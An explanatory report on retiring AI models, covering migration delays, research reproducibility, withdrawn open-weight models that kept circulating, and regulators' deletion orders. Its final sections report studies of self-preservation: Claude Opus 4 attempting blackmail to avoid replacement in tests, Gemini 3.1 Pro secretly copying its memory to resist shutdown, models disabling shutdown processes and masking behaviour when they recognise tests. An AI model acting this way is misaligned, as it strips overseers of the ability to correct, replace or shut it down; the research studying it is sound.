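A late share of 89% means odds of 0.89 ÷ 0.11, or about 8.1. Multiplying those odds by 0.22 gives about 1.8, which is a late share of 1.8 ÷ 2.8, or roughly 64%. So most migrations would still be late even with six months' notice.

The individual retirements fit this formula rather badly. The table shows some of them, with late shares from before Kim's correction for false matches.

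| Retired model or service | Notice | Late migrations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 days | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 days | 79% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 days | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 days | 59% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 days | 97% |
| GPT-4o realtime preview | 234 days | 71% |
| Assistants API | 365 days | 14% |

Across five OpenAI retirements with roughly six to eight months' notice, about 78% of migrations were late, more than the formula predicts. For a year's notice, it predicts that about 41% will be late, but only 13% of migrations from the Assistants API were. These errors arise because one formula is fitted to both a group of models and a very different service. Developers who used the Assistants API had to rewrite code, and a large job encourages people to plan ahead. Replacing a model can be as simple as changing its name, which is easy to put off.

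The comparison also covers only 13 retirements, and all the short notices came from Anthropic, so some other difference between the companies' customers could explain part of the effect. When Kim added Google's models, treating their "earliest" shutdown dates as a year's notice, the coefficient shrank to −0.95. Tripling the notice would then reduce late migrations only from 89% to about 74%.

A shutdown date may have little effect on developers if the company postpones it. In March 2026, Google postponed the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 31 March to 1 June. Developers moved away from the model at a nearly constant rate from February to July, with no rush before either date. By contrast, in the week after each of three Anthropic retirements, developers made 25 times as many fixes as in a normal week.

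Longer notice probably helps, but a warning also has to reach someone who can act on it. Kim points out that an email to the person who opened the account may go to a contractor who has since left. A provider could include a warning in the model's responses, and developers could set their tools to reject code that names a model close to retirement.

### Four ways to fail

The simplest failure is visible, because the provider returns an error and a feature stops working. The two readers found signs of breakage in 63% of late migrations from Anthropic's models, 29% of those from Google's and 19% of those from OpenAI's.

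Other failures are silent. Programmers often write code that catches errors so that one failed request does not crash the program. If that code substitutes a default answer, users may not realise that the model has gone. In one project, a feature for identifying breeds returned "Golden Retriever" every time. In another, AI analysis failed unnoticed for weeks after Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash. Silent failures appeared in 14 of 180 genuine migrations, or 8%. The true share is probably higher, because developers write commits only about the failures they discover.

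A program can also fail after a developer switches it to a new model, because the new model may reject a setting that the old one accepted. The same can happen when Google reroutes requests. Anthropic has been removing "temperature", the setting that controls randomness. Its models from Claude 4.7 onwards return an error if a program sets temperature to anything but the default, and the API version of 21 October 2026 rejects the setting for every model.

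The last kind of failure affects developers who chose a dated snapshot to keep their software's behavior consistent. Their program stops when the provider retires that snapshot. This seems uncommon, since the readers agreed that a snapshot had caused the problem in only six of 118 genuine migrations.

### How much work is a replacement?

In 94% of migrations, developers had to edit the program's source code because they had written the model's name there instead of in a separate settings file. In about a quarter, they changed the name in three or more files. Most changes were small, but more complex programs took more work.

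| Kind of program | Median files changed | Median lines added |
|---|---|---|
| Only sends prompts | 2 | 6 |
| Agent that uses other tools | 5 | 63 |
| Searches documents before answering | 7 | 155 |
| Uses a fine-tuned model | 14 | 693 |

Programs that search documents can be particularly hard to move to a new model. They use an embedding model, which turns each document into a list of numbers, to find texts with similar meanings. Numbers from different models are not comparable, so a company that loses its embedding model has to process its whole archive again. When OpenAI mistakenly listed an embedding model for retirement in April 2026, a developer argued in *Deprecation notice* that providers should give a year's notice before retiring such models.

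The figure for fine-tuned models comes from only 62 commits. Among the migrations the two readers confirmed as genuine, the medians for the three more complex kinds of program were between 224 and 411 lines. Counting lines of code also misses most of the effort. A customer who loses a fine-tuned model still has the training examples but has to train and test another model.

Sometimes the provider offers no equivalent model to train. OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the end date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano. It recommended newer models such as GPT-5.4 mini, which customers cannot fine-tune. They could train a model from the GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 families instead, but those will close in January 2027. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a developer asked whether the money spent on fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted.

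Microsoft planned to keep fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o running on its cloud until 31 March 2027. But customers had to bring their training data and retrain the model there, and new customers had to start by 31 March 2026. That deadline passed more than six months before OpenAI announced its January shutdown.

Few developers leave a provider that retires their model. Among commits that named a replacement, only 8% moved to another company, and a further 16% added a second provider. Projects that had broken were no more likely to leave than the others. Kim argues that providers could therefore give longer notice without losing many customers. But the same finding suggests that short notice loses them few customers too, so they have little commercial reason to change.

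Some developers send requests through software that can pass them to several providers. Only 3% of migrations involved projects that already had such software, and 70% of those migrations were still late. It would be more useful in an emergency like the one in June 2026, when customers lost Claude Fable 5 within hours, with no notice period.

### Why a better model can fail at an old task

A new model can have a higher average score than the old one and still be worse at the task a particular customer needs. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) measured this by giving 900 test questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked each model every question 50 times, because a model may answer correctly once and wrongly the next time. They counted a change as reliable only if it passed a statistical test and the success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points.

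On a set of 100 hard maths problems, GPT-5.5 did reliably better than GPT-5.4 on 17 and reliably worse on six, and its average score was 7.3 points higher. A company that chose a replacement by average score would see an improvement, but its product would get worse if it depended on problems like those six.

Small differences in format can also cause failures. On a test of following precise instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 under strict marking, but the gap almost disappeared when the marking ignored superficial formatting. A program that expects an exact format could reject an answer over a change that a person might not notice.

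*Evaluating Diverse Large Language Models for Automatic and General Bug Reproduction* (2023) reports that tests written by the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo reproduced 164 software bugs, while tests written by the June snapshot reproduced only 72. The newer model wrote complete test files, which the researchers' software could not process, instead of single tests, so the lower number did not show that the model had become worse at understanding bugs.

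Xu and Wu deliberately chose tests on which the models were inconsistent, so such changes are probably rarer in easy, routine work. They can still matter in a program that makes many requests. In *Prompt Migration* (2025), Tripathi, Nema and colleagues describe their company Tursio's search product, which turns ordinary questions into database queries. It passed all of the company's tests with GPT-4-32k. After OpenAI announced that model's retirement, the company tried the same prompts on newer models. GPT-4.1 passed 98% of the tests and GPT-4.5 preview passed 97.3%.

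Even a loss that small can affect many searches, because each search makes 33 requests to language models on average. If, for illustration, each request independently had a 2% chance of failing, about half of all searches would include at least one failure. One cause of the loss was that GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally. When asked about a trend "over time", it might not put the results in date order unless the prompt said so. After Tripathi and colleagues wrote more explicit prompts, GPT-4.1 passed every test. Tursio had to switch models twice because OpenAI soon retired its first replacement, GPT-4.5 preview, with three months' notice.

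Testing a replacement properly takes time and people. Verint, a software company, had to replace the model in a question-answering system that handles 5.3 million interactions a month. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Verint's researchers checked automatic scores against a limited number of human judgements, so that staff did not have to read every answer. They compared possible replacements on correctness, style and how the models refused questions. Most open-source developers seem to do much less. Only 4.5% of the commit messages that Kim matched mentioned any such evaluation.

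### Research that nobody can rerun

A replacement model can keep a developer's software working, but it doesn't let scientists repeat an old experiment exactly. If a researcher repeats a study with a newer model and gets a different result, the cause may be the new model or a mistake in the original study. The researcher needs the original model to find out which.

An early dispute over the effects of retiring a model concerned Codex, a code-writing model from 2021 that shares its name with OpenAI's current coding product. On 20 March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model three days later. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* counted 96 papers that mentioned Codex in their abstracts. After users complained, OpenAI promised to keep supporting the model for researchers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model,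 recommends GPT3.5 instead*.

Researchers had to apply for access, and AI Snake Oil objected that OpenAI had not explained who would qualify or how long access would last. OpenAI was still running the main Codex model in June 2023, when its *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023) recorded a short fault. Its list of retirements gives that model a second shutdown date of 4 January 2024, so the exception seems to have given some researchers about nine more months.

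In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat published software engineering experiments. They examined 85 papers from two 2024 conferences and found 18 that used OpenAI's models and seemed to provide everything needed to repeat the work. Only five would run, and the team could not fully reproduce any of them. One had relied mostly on Codex, so most of its experiments could not be repeated.

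Missing code and data were a bigger obstacle than retired models. Of the 85 papers, 35 provided no code or data, and another 15 provided too little to use. Missing details also caused trouble when the model was still in service. One paper reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 80% of Python programs into other languages, but did not say which version it used. Angermeir and colleagues used the June 2023 snapshot and got a success rate of about 46% to 55%. They could not tell how much of the gap came from using a different version.

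Nobody can now repeat most of their reruns either. At least four of the five used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshots that OpenAI scheduled for shutdown on 23 October 2026. *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) confirmed that the GPT-4 shutdown went ahead.

The problem affects a large share of recent research on language. In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026), Dong, Locatelli and colleagues searched 74,029 papers from the main archive of language research and found 20,575 that used hosted models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, 34% of those papers had used at least one model that had already shut down. The share must be higher now, since GPT-4 was the model the papers used most often. Only 14% of mentions of hosted models gave an exact snapshot.

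Most studies compare several models, so part of a paper can usually still be checked after one model is retired. In June, 1,348 of the papers, or about 7%, had lost every hosted model they used from the three companies.

*Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) examined 8,931 mentions of models in the abstracts of biomedical papers. In 42% of them, the provider had retired the model before publication or would retire it within two years afterwards. A third of the papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared after Anthropic had retired it. Models now stay in service for about a year, and peer review can take up much of that time.

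*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) describes a study that tested 15 hosted models between 30 May and 11 June 2026. By 17 August, ten of the models were no longer available, so the study could no longer be repeated in full.

Researchers can preserve some of the evidence by publishing every answer a model gave, along with the date and exact version, as Xu and Wu did for their tests. Other scientists can then check the scoring and statistics, but once the model is retired they cannot ask it a new question or test whether a slightly different prompt would have changed the result.

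Wolfrath and colleagues recommend using open-weight models for work that others may need to repeat years later, and storing a copy of the weights with the paper. This approach suits studies that use a model as a tool. For example, Dong and colleagues used Gemma 4, whose weights anyone can keep, to find the names of models in the papers. Wolfrath and colleagues used a GPT-4o snapshot for the same task, and OpenAI will shut that snapshot down in January.

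Researchers who want to study a particular hosted model cannot substitute an open-weight one. Anthropic acknowledges that retirement ends researchers' access for "ongoing and comparative studies", and it has kept Claude Opus 3 available on request. OpenAI has made no similar arrangement for the version of GPT-4o that ChatGPT used, so outside researchers cannot repeat the clinicians' comparison of that model with GPT-5.

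## Can a withdrawn model be taken out of circulation?

When a company retires a hosted model, outsiders can no longer run it, but the company usually still can. Storing a model's weights costs very little compared with keeping chips ready to run them, and Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its past models. In August 2025, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back to ChatGPT a few days after removing it. Unless somebody steals the weights, the company controls how long users are shut out.

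A company that deleted a model's weights could train a similar model, but probably not the same one. In The Decoder's *Why GPT-4o's "personality" can't be recreated*, roon, the OpenAI employee who had criticised GPT-4o, explains that training depends partly on chance, so a model's personality can change from one training run to the next even if the data stay the same.

The developer of an open-weight model has much less control, since anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep and share them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the developer can't be sure that users will install a corrected version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that nobody can monitor these models centrally. The developer therefore can't count the copies.

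### Three models that outlived their withdrawal

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released a language model called WizardLM-2 and deleted it a few hours later. They had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic answers, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. Several people had already downloaded the model and reposted it on GitHub and Hugging Face. OctoAI, which ran open-weight models for customers, had also put WizardLM-2 on its service. It kept the model there and published its own toxicity tests.

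By March 2025, Hugging Face listed 19 compressed versions of the most advanced WizardLM-2 model, according to the page for one of them, XelotX's *WizardLM 2 8x22B GGUF*. Compression stores each weight less precisely, which makes a model smaller and cheaper to run but can reduce its quality. In July 2026, more than two years after the withdrawal, *WizardLM-2 8x22B*, a repost by a user called alpindale, still had 9,808 downloads a month.

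Companies also kept selling access to the model. *WizardLM-2 8x22B* (2024), its page on the AI model marketplace OpenRouter, lists a release date of 16 April 2024 and no provider since 18 November 2026. Microsoft withdrew the model within hours, yet it was still on sale 31 months later. By comparison, Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku after 25 months. OpenRouter doesn't explain why the last provider stopped, but low demand is a likelier reason than Microsoft's withdrawal.

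The continued circulation of WizardLM-2 may have done little harm, because Microsoft withdrew it over a skipped test rather than a known danger. Microsoft had a more serious reason for withdrawing VibeVoice, which turns a script into speech for up to four speakers and can imitate a real person's voice from a recording. It released the model on 25 August 2025 and removed the code for generating speech eleven days later because people had used the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", according to Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025). Microsoft did not describe the misuse.

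By then volunteers had made a backup, which their timeline on GitHub (2025) dates to 4 September, the day before Microsoft published its explanation. Microsoft also disabled downloads of the larger version of the model, according to a copy of the model's documentation in GitCode's *VibeVoice-TTS*. But a repost of that version by the user aoi-ot had 18,200 downloads about a week after the withdrawal.

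Microsoft had little legal power to stop this. Another user, LeeAeron, argues in *VibeVoice-7B* that the model's MIT licence permits redistribution, and invites any rights holder who disagrees to file a copyright complaint. The argument seems sound, since the licence expressly lets people copy and distribute what it covers.

The larger version has since become easier to use in some ways. Hugging Face's *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)* adapts it to a widely used programming library and includes instructions for imitating a voice. Another developer has adapted it to speak Hindi. Microsoft had objected to the misuse, but it never completely withdrew the smaller version. In August 2026 it was still hosting the weights on the page *VibeVoice-1.5B*, where even a casual user could get them.

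Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, had far more users than either of these models. Runway created it with funding from Stability AI. In December 2023, Stanford researchers reported that a dataset used to train such models contained links to sexual images of children. They also called a version of Stable Diffusion the most popular model for generating explicit imagery, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Runway deleted that version from Hugging Face in late August 2024.

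Runway described the removal as a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained. But days earlier, David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked the company why the model was still available. The timing suggests that his question at least hastened the removal, although Runway may already have planned it.

People downloaded the model from Hugging Face more than six million times in the month before it disappeared, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). By 7 September, volunteers had posted a copy on the same site under almost the same name. Hugging Face showed 3.77 million monthly downloads for that copy in April 2025 and 2.36 million in November. That is up to 63% of the original's monthly downloads after about eight months, and up to 39% after fifteen.

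The removal probably doesn't explain most of the decline, since newer image generators had appeared. The figures leave out other copies, including one on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, which also hosted hundreds of modified versions. They also overstate how many people downloaded the model, because software can download it automatically many times.

The removal barely hindered one casual user, who posted on Hugging Face's forum. In *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, aki0327 assumed that the error on Runway's old page was a licence agreement problem and asked for access. Another member replied with the address of the copy.

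### When a hosting site bans a model

Runway had deleted its own page, but Hugging Face had not banned the model, so anyone could post it there again. A ban by the site itself should work better, and Civitai's ban on models designed to recreate real people's likenesses is a test of this. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that Civitai introduced the ban in May 2025, after new regulations and pressure from payment processors. Many people had used these models to make sexual images without the subjects' consent.

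Most of these models are adapters, small files that change what a larger image generator produces. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) found 33,804 adapters of real people among 221,304 items on Civitai before the ban. Users then saved more than 5,000 of the banned models and reposted them on Hugging Face, as 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported.

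If the two counts cover the same kinds of file, about 15% of the models reappeared on Hugging Face, so someone looking for a model of a particular person would have been less likely to find one on a major site. The ban may have reduced use by less than this suggests, because users probably saved the most popular models first, and many of the others may still be on people's own computers.

Several large sites could ban the same model together. They could easily recognise exact copies, because identical files have identical digital fingerprints, but compressing a model or training it further changes its fingerprint. Such altered versions are common. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found that people had repackaged modified models an average of 2.4 times each, and that copies remained available after a site removed the account that had posted them.

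### Imitating a model that has gone

People who lose a hosted model have no copy to repost, but they can try to imitate it. The simplest way is to give another model a description of the old one's manner and some saved conversations to follow, as a GPT-4o fan might do with GPT-5.2. This can change the new model's tone, but its own training still determines what it knows and which requests it refuses.

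Distillation, or training another model on the old one's answers, goes further because it changes the new model's weights. The new model learns patterns that are common in those answers, but they give it little information about how the old model would respond to very different prompts. Suppose a user has saved 5,000 exchanges with GPT-4o, mostly about daily life and creative writing. A model trained on them might pick up GPT-4o's jokes and phrasing but would learn almost nothing about how GPT-4o explained chemistry or responded to someone in crisis.

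Anyone training a new model to imitate the old one has to collect the old model's answers before it shuts down. A business with API access can collect many during the notice period, but most ChatGPT users have only their own conversations. After the shutdown, nobody can collect missing answers or compare the imitation with the original.

Retiring a model is therefore better at ending access to its personality than at stopping its abilities from spreading. If OpenAI can't reproduce a personality from the same data, outsiders with a small sample of answers are unlikely to do so. But a model that has learned to write working code from another model's examples can be useful without resembling it in any other way.

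### Orders to destroy models

Deleting the weights goes further than retirement, because the company can no longer restart the model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) first ordered this in 2019, in its case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had deceptively obtained Facebook users' data. The order covered "any algorithms or equations" that came even partly from the data, according to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship. FTC commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, quoted by the law firm Mintz (2024), reasoned that companies that collect data illegally should not profit from the data or from an algorithm built with it.

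The best-documented case is Everalbum, the company behind the photo-storage app Ever. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. A settlement announced in January 2021 required the company to delete those photos and "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" using biometric information from Ever's users, according to Haislmaier and Sudentas (2021). Commissioner Rohit Chopra called this an "important course correction" because earlier settlements had fined Google $170 million and Facebook $5 billion but let both keep such algorithms, according to JOLT Digest.

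In 2022 the FTC reached a similar settlement with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over Kurbo, its weight-loss app for children. The agency said the app had collected children's data without proper parental consent. WW had to delete the data and any algorithms derived from it. It also had to pay a $1.5 million penalty (RTInsights, *Algorithmic Destruction*).

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and the system wrongly flagged customers. The FTC's December 2023 order required the company to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them, and to tell outside companies that had received them to do the same. The order also banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years.

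Christina Lee's *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2026) distinguishes orders based on how a company obtained its data from orders based on the harm a model causes in use, and concludes that deletion is often the wrong remedy. In the Rite Aid order, the five-year ban on facial recognition probably protected customers more than the deletion did, because a shop that deletes a faulty system can buy another.

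Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues in *The Deletion Remedy* that deletion can also be disproportionately harsh, because a company may have to destroy a whole model even if the improper data contributed little to it. Deletion can also be too mild for a large company, which LexBlog argues could collect new data and rebuild a model within days or weeks. Rebuilding that quickly is plausible for a small facial recognition model like Everalbum's, but much less so for a frontier language model, which takes far more time and money to train.

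Regulators are still using or considering the remedy. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy authorities, issued an opinion on models built with unlawfully processed personal data. Possible penalties range up to and including deletion of the model, according to *What Happens If an AI Model Is Developed With Unlawfully Processed Personal Data* (Kagan, 2024). In 2026 the AI company Clarifai deleted about three million photos of OkCupid dating site users, along with facial recognition models trained on them. BTW Media's *Clarifai deletes OkCupid data after FTC probe* connects the deletion with an FTC case involving OkCupid's owner, Match Group. Clarifai had received the photos in 2014, so it could have used the models for years before deleting them.

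### How can anyone check?

The FTC depends heavily on what the company tells it. Everalbum had to submit a compliance report within a year. The World Privacy Forum, an advocacy group, asked the FTC to make the report public, and the FTC promised to do so, according to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*. A company that lies in such a report risks further penalties, and a former employee may expose it.

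An inspector could do more by comparing training records with the files on the company's servers and backups. The records should show which models used the banned data and whether the company later built other models from them. But no inspection can prove that nobody kept a copy. cstr's *VibeVoice-7B GGUF* recommends a compressed version of VibeVoice that is only 5.8 GB, small enough to fit on a cheap memory stick.

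An order against a developer also can't retrieve weights that the public has already downloaded. Deletion is therefore most effective for a model that never left the company's servers. Ordinary retirement already keeps such a model from users, but deletion means the company loses it too.

### Casual users and determined ones

| Measure | Effect on casual users | Effect on determined users |
|---|---|---|
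| Retiring a hosted model | They lose the model | They can only imitate it |
| Deleting the developer's page for an open-weight model | They may have to search for a copy | Almost none |
| A ban by a hosting site | They find fewer copies | They use saved copies or other sites |
| Destroying a hosted model's weights | They lose the model permanently | They can only imitate it, unless a copy has leaked |

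Withdrawing an open-weight model also hinders casual users more when the model is large. WizardLM-2's most advanced version has 141 billion weights, which take up 282 GB at two bytes each. Even at half a byte each, they need about 70 GB, more memory than most home computers have. Most people could use the model only through a company that ran it for them, and they lost the easiest way to do so when the last provider on OpenRouter stopped running it in November 2026. The compressed VibeVoice needs only about 7 GB, so it can run on many ordinary laptops, though slowly without a graphics chip. Withdrawing a model of that size does little to limit access once people have copied it.

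## Does retiring models create safety and welfare risks of its own?

On 4 November 2025, Anthropic published commitments on retiring models and argued that retirement carries risks beyond the losses to users and researchers. In tests, some Claude models had acted against their developers' wishes when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. Anthropic also raised the possibility that AI models have experiences or preferences that matter morally, a question known as model welfare, but called this its most speculative concern.

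### Blackmail in a fictional office

The main evidence comes from the Claude 4 system card, the test report Anthropic published with the models in May 2025. Testers told Claude Opus 4 that it was an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails implying that the company would soon replace it with another AI system, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. They also instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. It tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs, even though the emails said that the new system was more capable and shared its values. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the new system had different values.

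The testers deliberately left the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. When it had other options, it strongly preferred harmless ones, such as emailing pleas to managers. Anthropic found such extreme behaviour rare and hard to produce in the finished model, and saw no sign of it in ordinary use. The 84% rate comes from a situation designed to provoke blackmail, so it is weak evidence of how often a model facing a real retirement would misbehave.

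Anthropic later tested 16 models, including some from other developers. Models from every developer misbehaved in at least some cases when that was the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goals, according to a passage Willison quotes.

### Have newer models stopped doing this?

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trace the behaviour mainly to a gap in safety training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, with no examples of a model using tools such as email. They think that in an unfamiliar situation, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it like science fiction. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

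Training Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced its average rate of misbehaviour in three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. The Jerusalem Post reported in May 2026 that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had received a perfect score on Anthropic's tests of this kind.

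Some of that improvement may come from models recognising the test. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in the original scenario, but did so about 7% of the time when researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with noticing a test. Anthropic had also trained Sonnet 4.5 on similar scenarios, so its score on this one is weaker evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

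Some models still resist shutdown in other tests. In one of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, Gemini 3.1 Pro was told to comply gracefully if its operator shut it down, but it first copied its memory files to a public website. When the operator told it to remove the copy, it secretly made another. The researchers were searching for failures, so this result doesn't show how common the behaviour is. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all the models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes misbehaved to protect themselves or another model, for example by disabling a shutdown process. Its researchers suggested that models may be copying a human reluctance to harm others, according to Fortune (2026).

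Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for a subtler effect. They gave 23 models 1,000 invented decisions about whether to replace an AI system with one that had better test scores. Each model judged every case twice, once in the role of the old system and once in the role of the new one. The researchers counted a case as biased if the model recommended keeping the old system when it played that system, but recommended replacing it when it played the newcomer:

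self-preservation rate = number of biased cases ÷ total number of cases

A model that judged only by the scores would give the same answer in both roles and have a rate of zero. Thirteen of the 23 models had rates above 40%. The rate was lowest for Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 3.5%, compared with 61% for GPT-5.2 and 78% for a fast version of Grok 4. Biased models typically cited the cost and risk of switching when playing the old system and dismissed both when playing the new one.

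The test may partly measure role-playing, since a model told that it is the new system might argue for that system to stay in character. The rates also differ greatly between closely related models. GPT-5.1's was 20%, a third of GPT-5.2's, which suggests that details of training matter more than any drive shared by all capable models. But one result supports Anthropic's view that how a company retires a model can matter. Models showed less bias when the researchers described the new system as a continuation of the old one, and more when they described it as a competitor.

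### Anthropic's promises

Anthropic proposed to reduce the risk partly through training and partly by retiring models in ways they are less likely to object to. It promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models that its own staff use heavily, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement about its development and use, and to record any preferences about future models, though it did not promise to act on them.

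Anthropic had already tried the interview on Claude Sonnet 3.6. The model's answers about its retirement were mostly neutral, but they included requests to standardise the interviews and to give more help to users attached to a retiring model. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published a page of advice for those users.

Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. The model told its interviewers, "I'm at peace with my own retirement." It also expressed interest in sharing its "musings, insights, or creative works" outside conversations with users. Anthropic suggested a blog, and the model agreed. The company planned to publish a weekly essay for at least three months. Staff would review each essay and could veto it, but would not edit it.

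Opus 3 also stayed available to paying users and, on request, through the API. Anthropic made this exception because many users and researchers were fond of the model and found it interesting to study, so the decision was not purely a response to the interview.

The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz said Anthropic's original commitments went further than anything he had seen from other AI companies (Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*). OpenAI and Google do not appear to have made similar promises since. They may well keep their old weights anyway, but they are free to delete them. OpenAI offers customers dedicated capacity for some retired models, but this is a commercial arrangement unrelated to the models' welfare.

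### What can a model's answers show?

One objection to the interviews is that a model's statements about its retirement depend on its training and on who is asking. Anthropic acknowledges that the context and the model's trust in the company can bias the answers. For example, Opus 3 agreed to the blog after its interviewers suggested it, but a model trained to be helpful might have agreed to many other suggestions.

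Training can produce pleas for survival. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) trained a model on answers that treated its continued operation as valuable. In one answer, the model says that it is not biologically alive, but that shutting it down would lose unfinished work and knowledge built up with users. After this training, the model also argued for its survival in new scenarios about shutdown and replacement. Training can presumably teach calm acceptance in the same way. In *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, Mowshowitz writes that Claude Opus 4.7 answers questions about its welfare as if Anthropic had trained it how to answer them.

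Anima Labs, a research group that opposes retirements, has the largest collection of evidence on the other side. It interviewed 14 Claude models 630 times about their own retirement. Anima Labs reports that every model preferred to continue, and that this held across several very different interviewers. This consistency makes it less likely that one interviewer's prompts produced the answers. Training could still have produced them, because Anthropic trained all the models.

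The group's data also show that newer Claude models object much less than older ones, according to *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Fiora Starlight, 2026). The essay was written on the group's behalf but published without its review. Fiora Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic. But if both objecting and not objecting count as signs of harm, no answer a model gives could count against the theory. A simpler explanation is that Anthropic changed its training, as Kutasov and colleagues describe.

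Some users found Sonnet 3.6's neutral answers hard to believe because the model had expressed distress about retirement when they talked to it. Mowshowitz doubts that either version is the "real" one, since the model adapts to each setting. One user he quotes proposed letting trusted outsiders conduct some of the interviews. That would show how much the answers depend on the interviewer, but not whether the model feels anything.

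The safety concern does not depend on the answer to that question. If an AI agent with access to a company's email tries to block its replacement, the company has a problem whether the agent is afraid or imitating a story. The interviews are therefore more useful for recording what a model tends to say and do than for finding out what it wants.

### Should a company try to placate its models?

Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, rejects keeping weights as a way to prevent dangerous behaviour. He argues that if a company has to adopt a policy because the alternative might provoke an AI, it should never have deployed that AI. Mowshowitz sees keeping weights as a way to build trust. Future models will learn from their training data how companies treated earlier ones, and he expects them to cooperate more if that treatment was good.

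Mowshowitz's argument is plausible, since models do learn from text about AI, but the benefit is unproven. Anthropic cites no test in its announcement of whether models behave better when told that the company will keep their weights. A simple test would be to add that promise to the emails in the blackmail scenario and compare the results. The evidence for retraining is much stronger. Haggstrom's objection is most convincing if a company relies on gestures instead of fixing the model, but Anthropic has not relied on gestures alone.

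Interviewing models about their retirement and publishing their essays, as in Opus 3's newsletter, may also encourage users to see them as people, and some users already grieve for retired models. The Decoder criticised the newsletter in the headline *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*. Anthropic could reply that grieving users were attached to the models before it did any of this, and that its pilot interview led it to publish advice for them. No study cited in this debate has measured the newsletter's effect on attachment.

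### Cheap insurance

Keeping the weights is the easiest of Anthropic's promises to defend, because storage is cheap and deletion is permanent. A model with a trillion weights of two bytes each would take up two terabytes, which would cost $600 a year to store at $25 per terabyte a month. Keeping the model in ordinary service, as in the earlier example, would cost about $1.26 million a year. Even someone who thinks it very unlikely that models have morally relevant preferences might accept the cost of storage, especially as the weights are also valuable to historians and researchers.

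The programmer Simon Willison, whom Mowshowitz quotes, supports archiving on those grounds alone. He dismisses the welfare argument, calling current models "a stateless bag of floating point numbers", but Haggstrom thinks uncertainty about AI sentience justifies some precaution.

Haggstrom worries mainly about security. If a company discovers after release that a model can help build biological weapons but keeps the weights, thieves could steal them or the model could copy them elsewhere. Anthropic's promise, as announced, has no exception for such a model. One of Haggstrom's readers suggested keeping the weights offline in a secure facility for a limited time, so that researchers could study the danger before the company deleted them. This would reduce the risk, but deleting the weights would break Anthropic's promise.

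Anthropic's commitment to preserve model weights also does not mention the software needed to run them, and it lasts only as long as the company does. Mowshowitz suggests arranging for someone else to take over the weights if Anthropic closes.

### Weights that nobody can use

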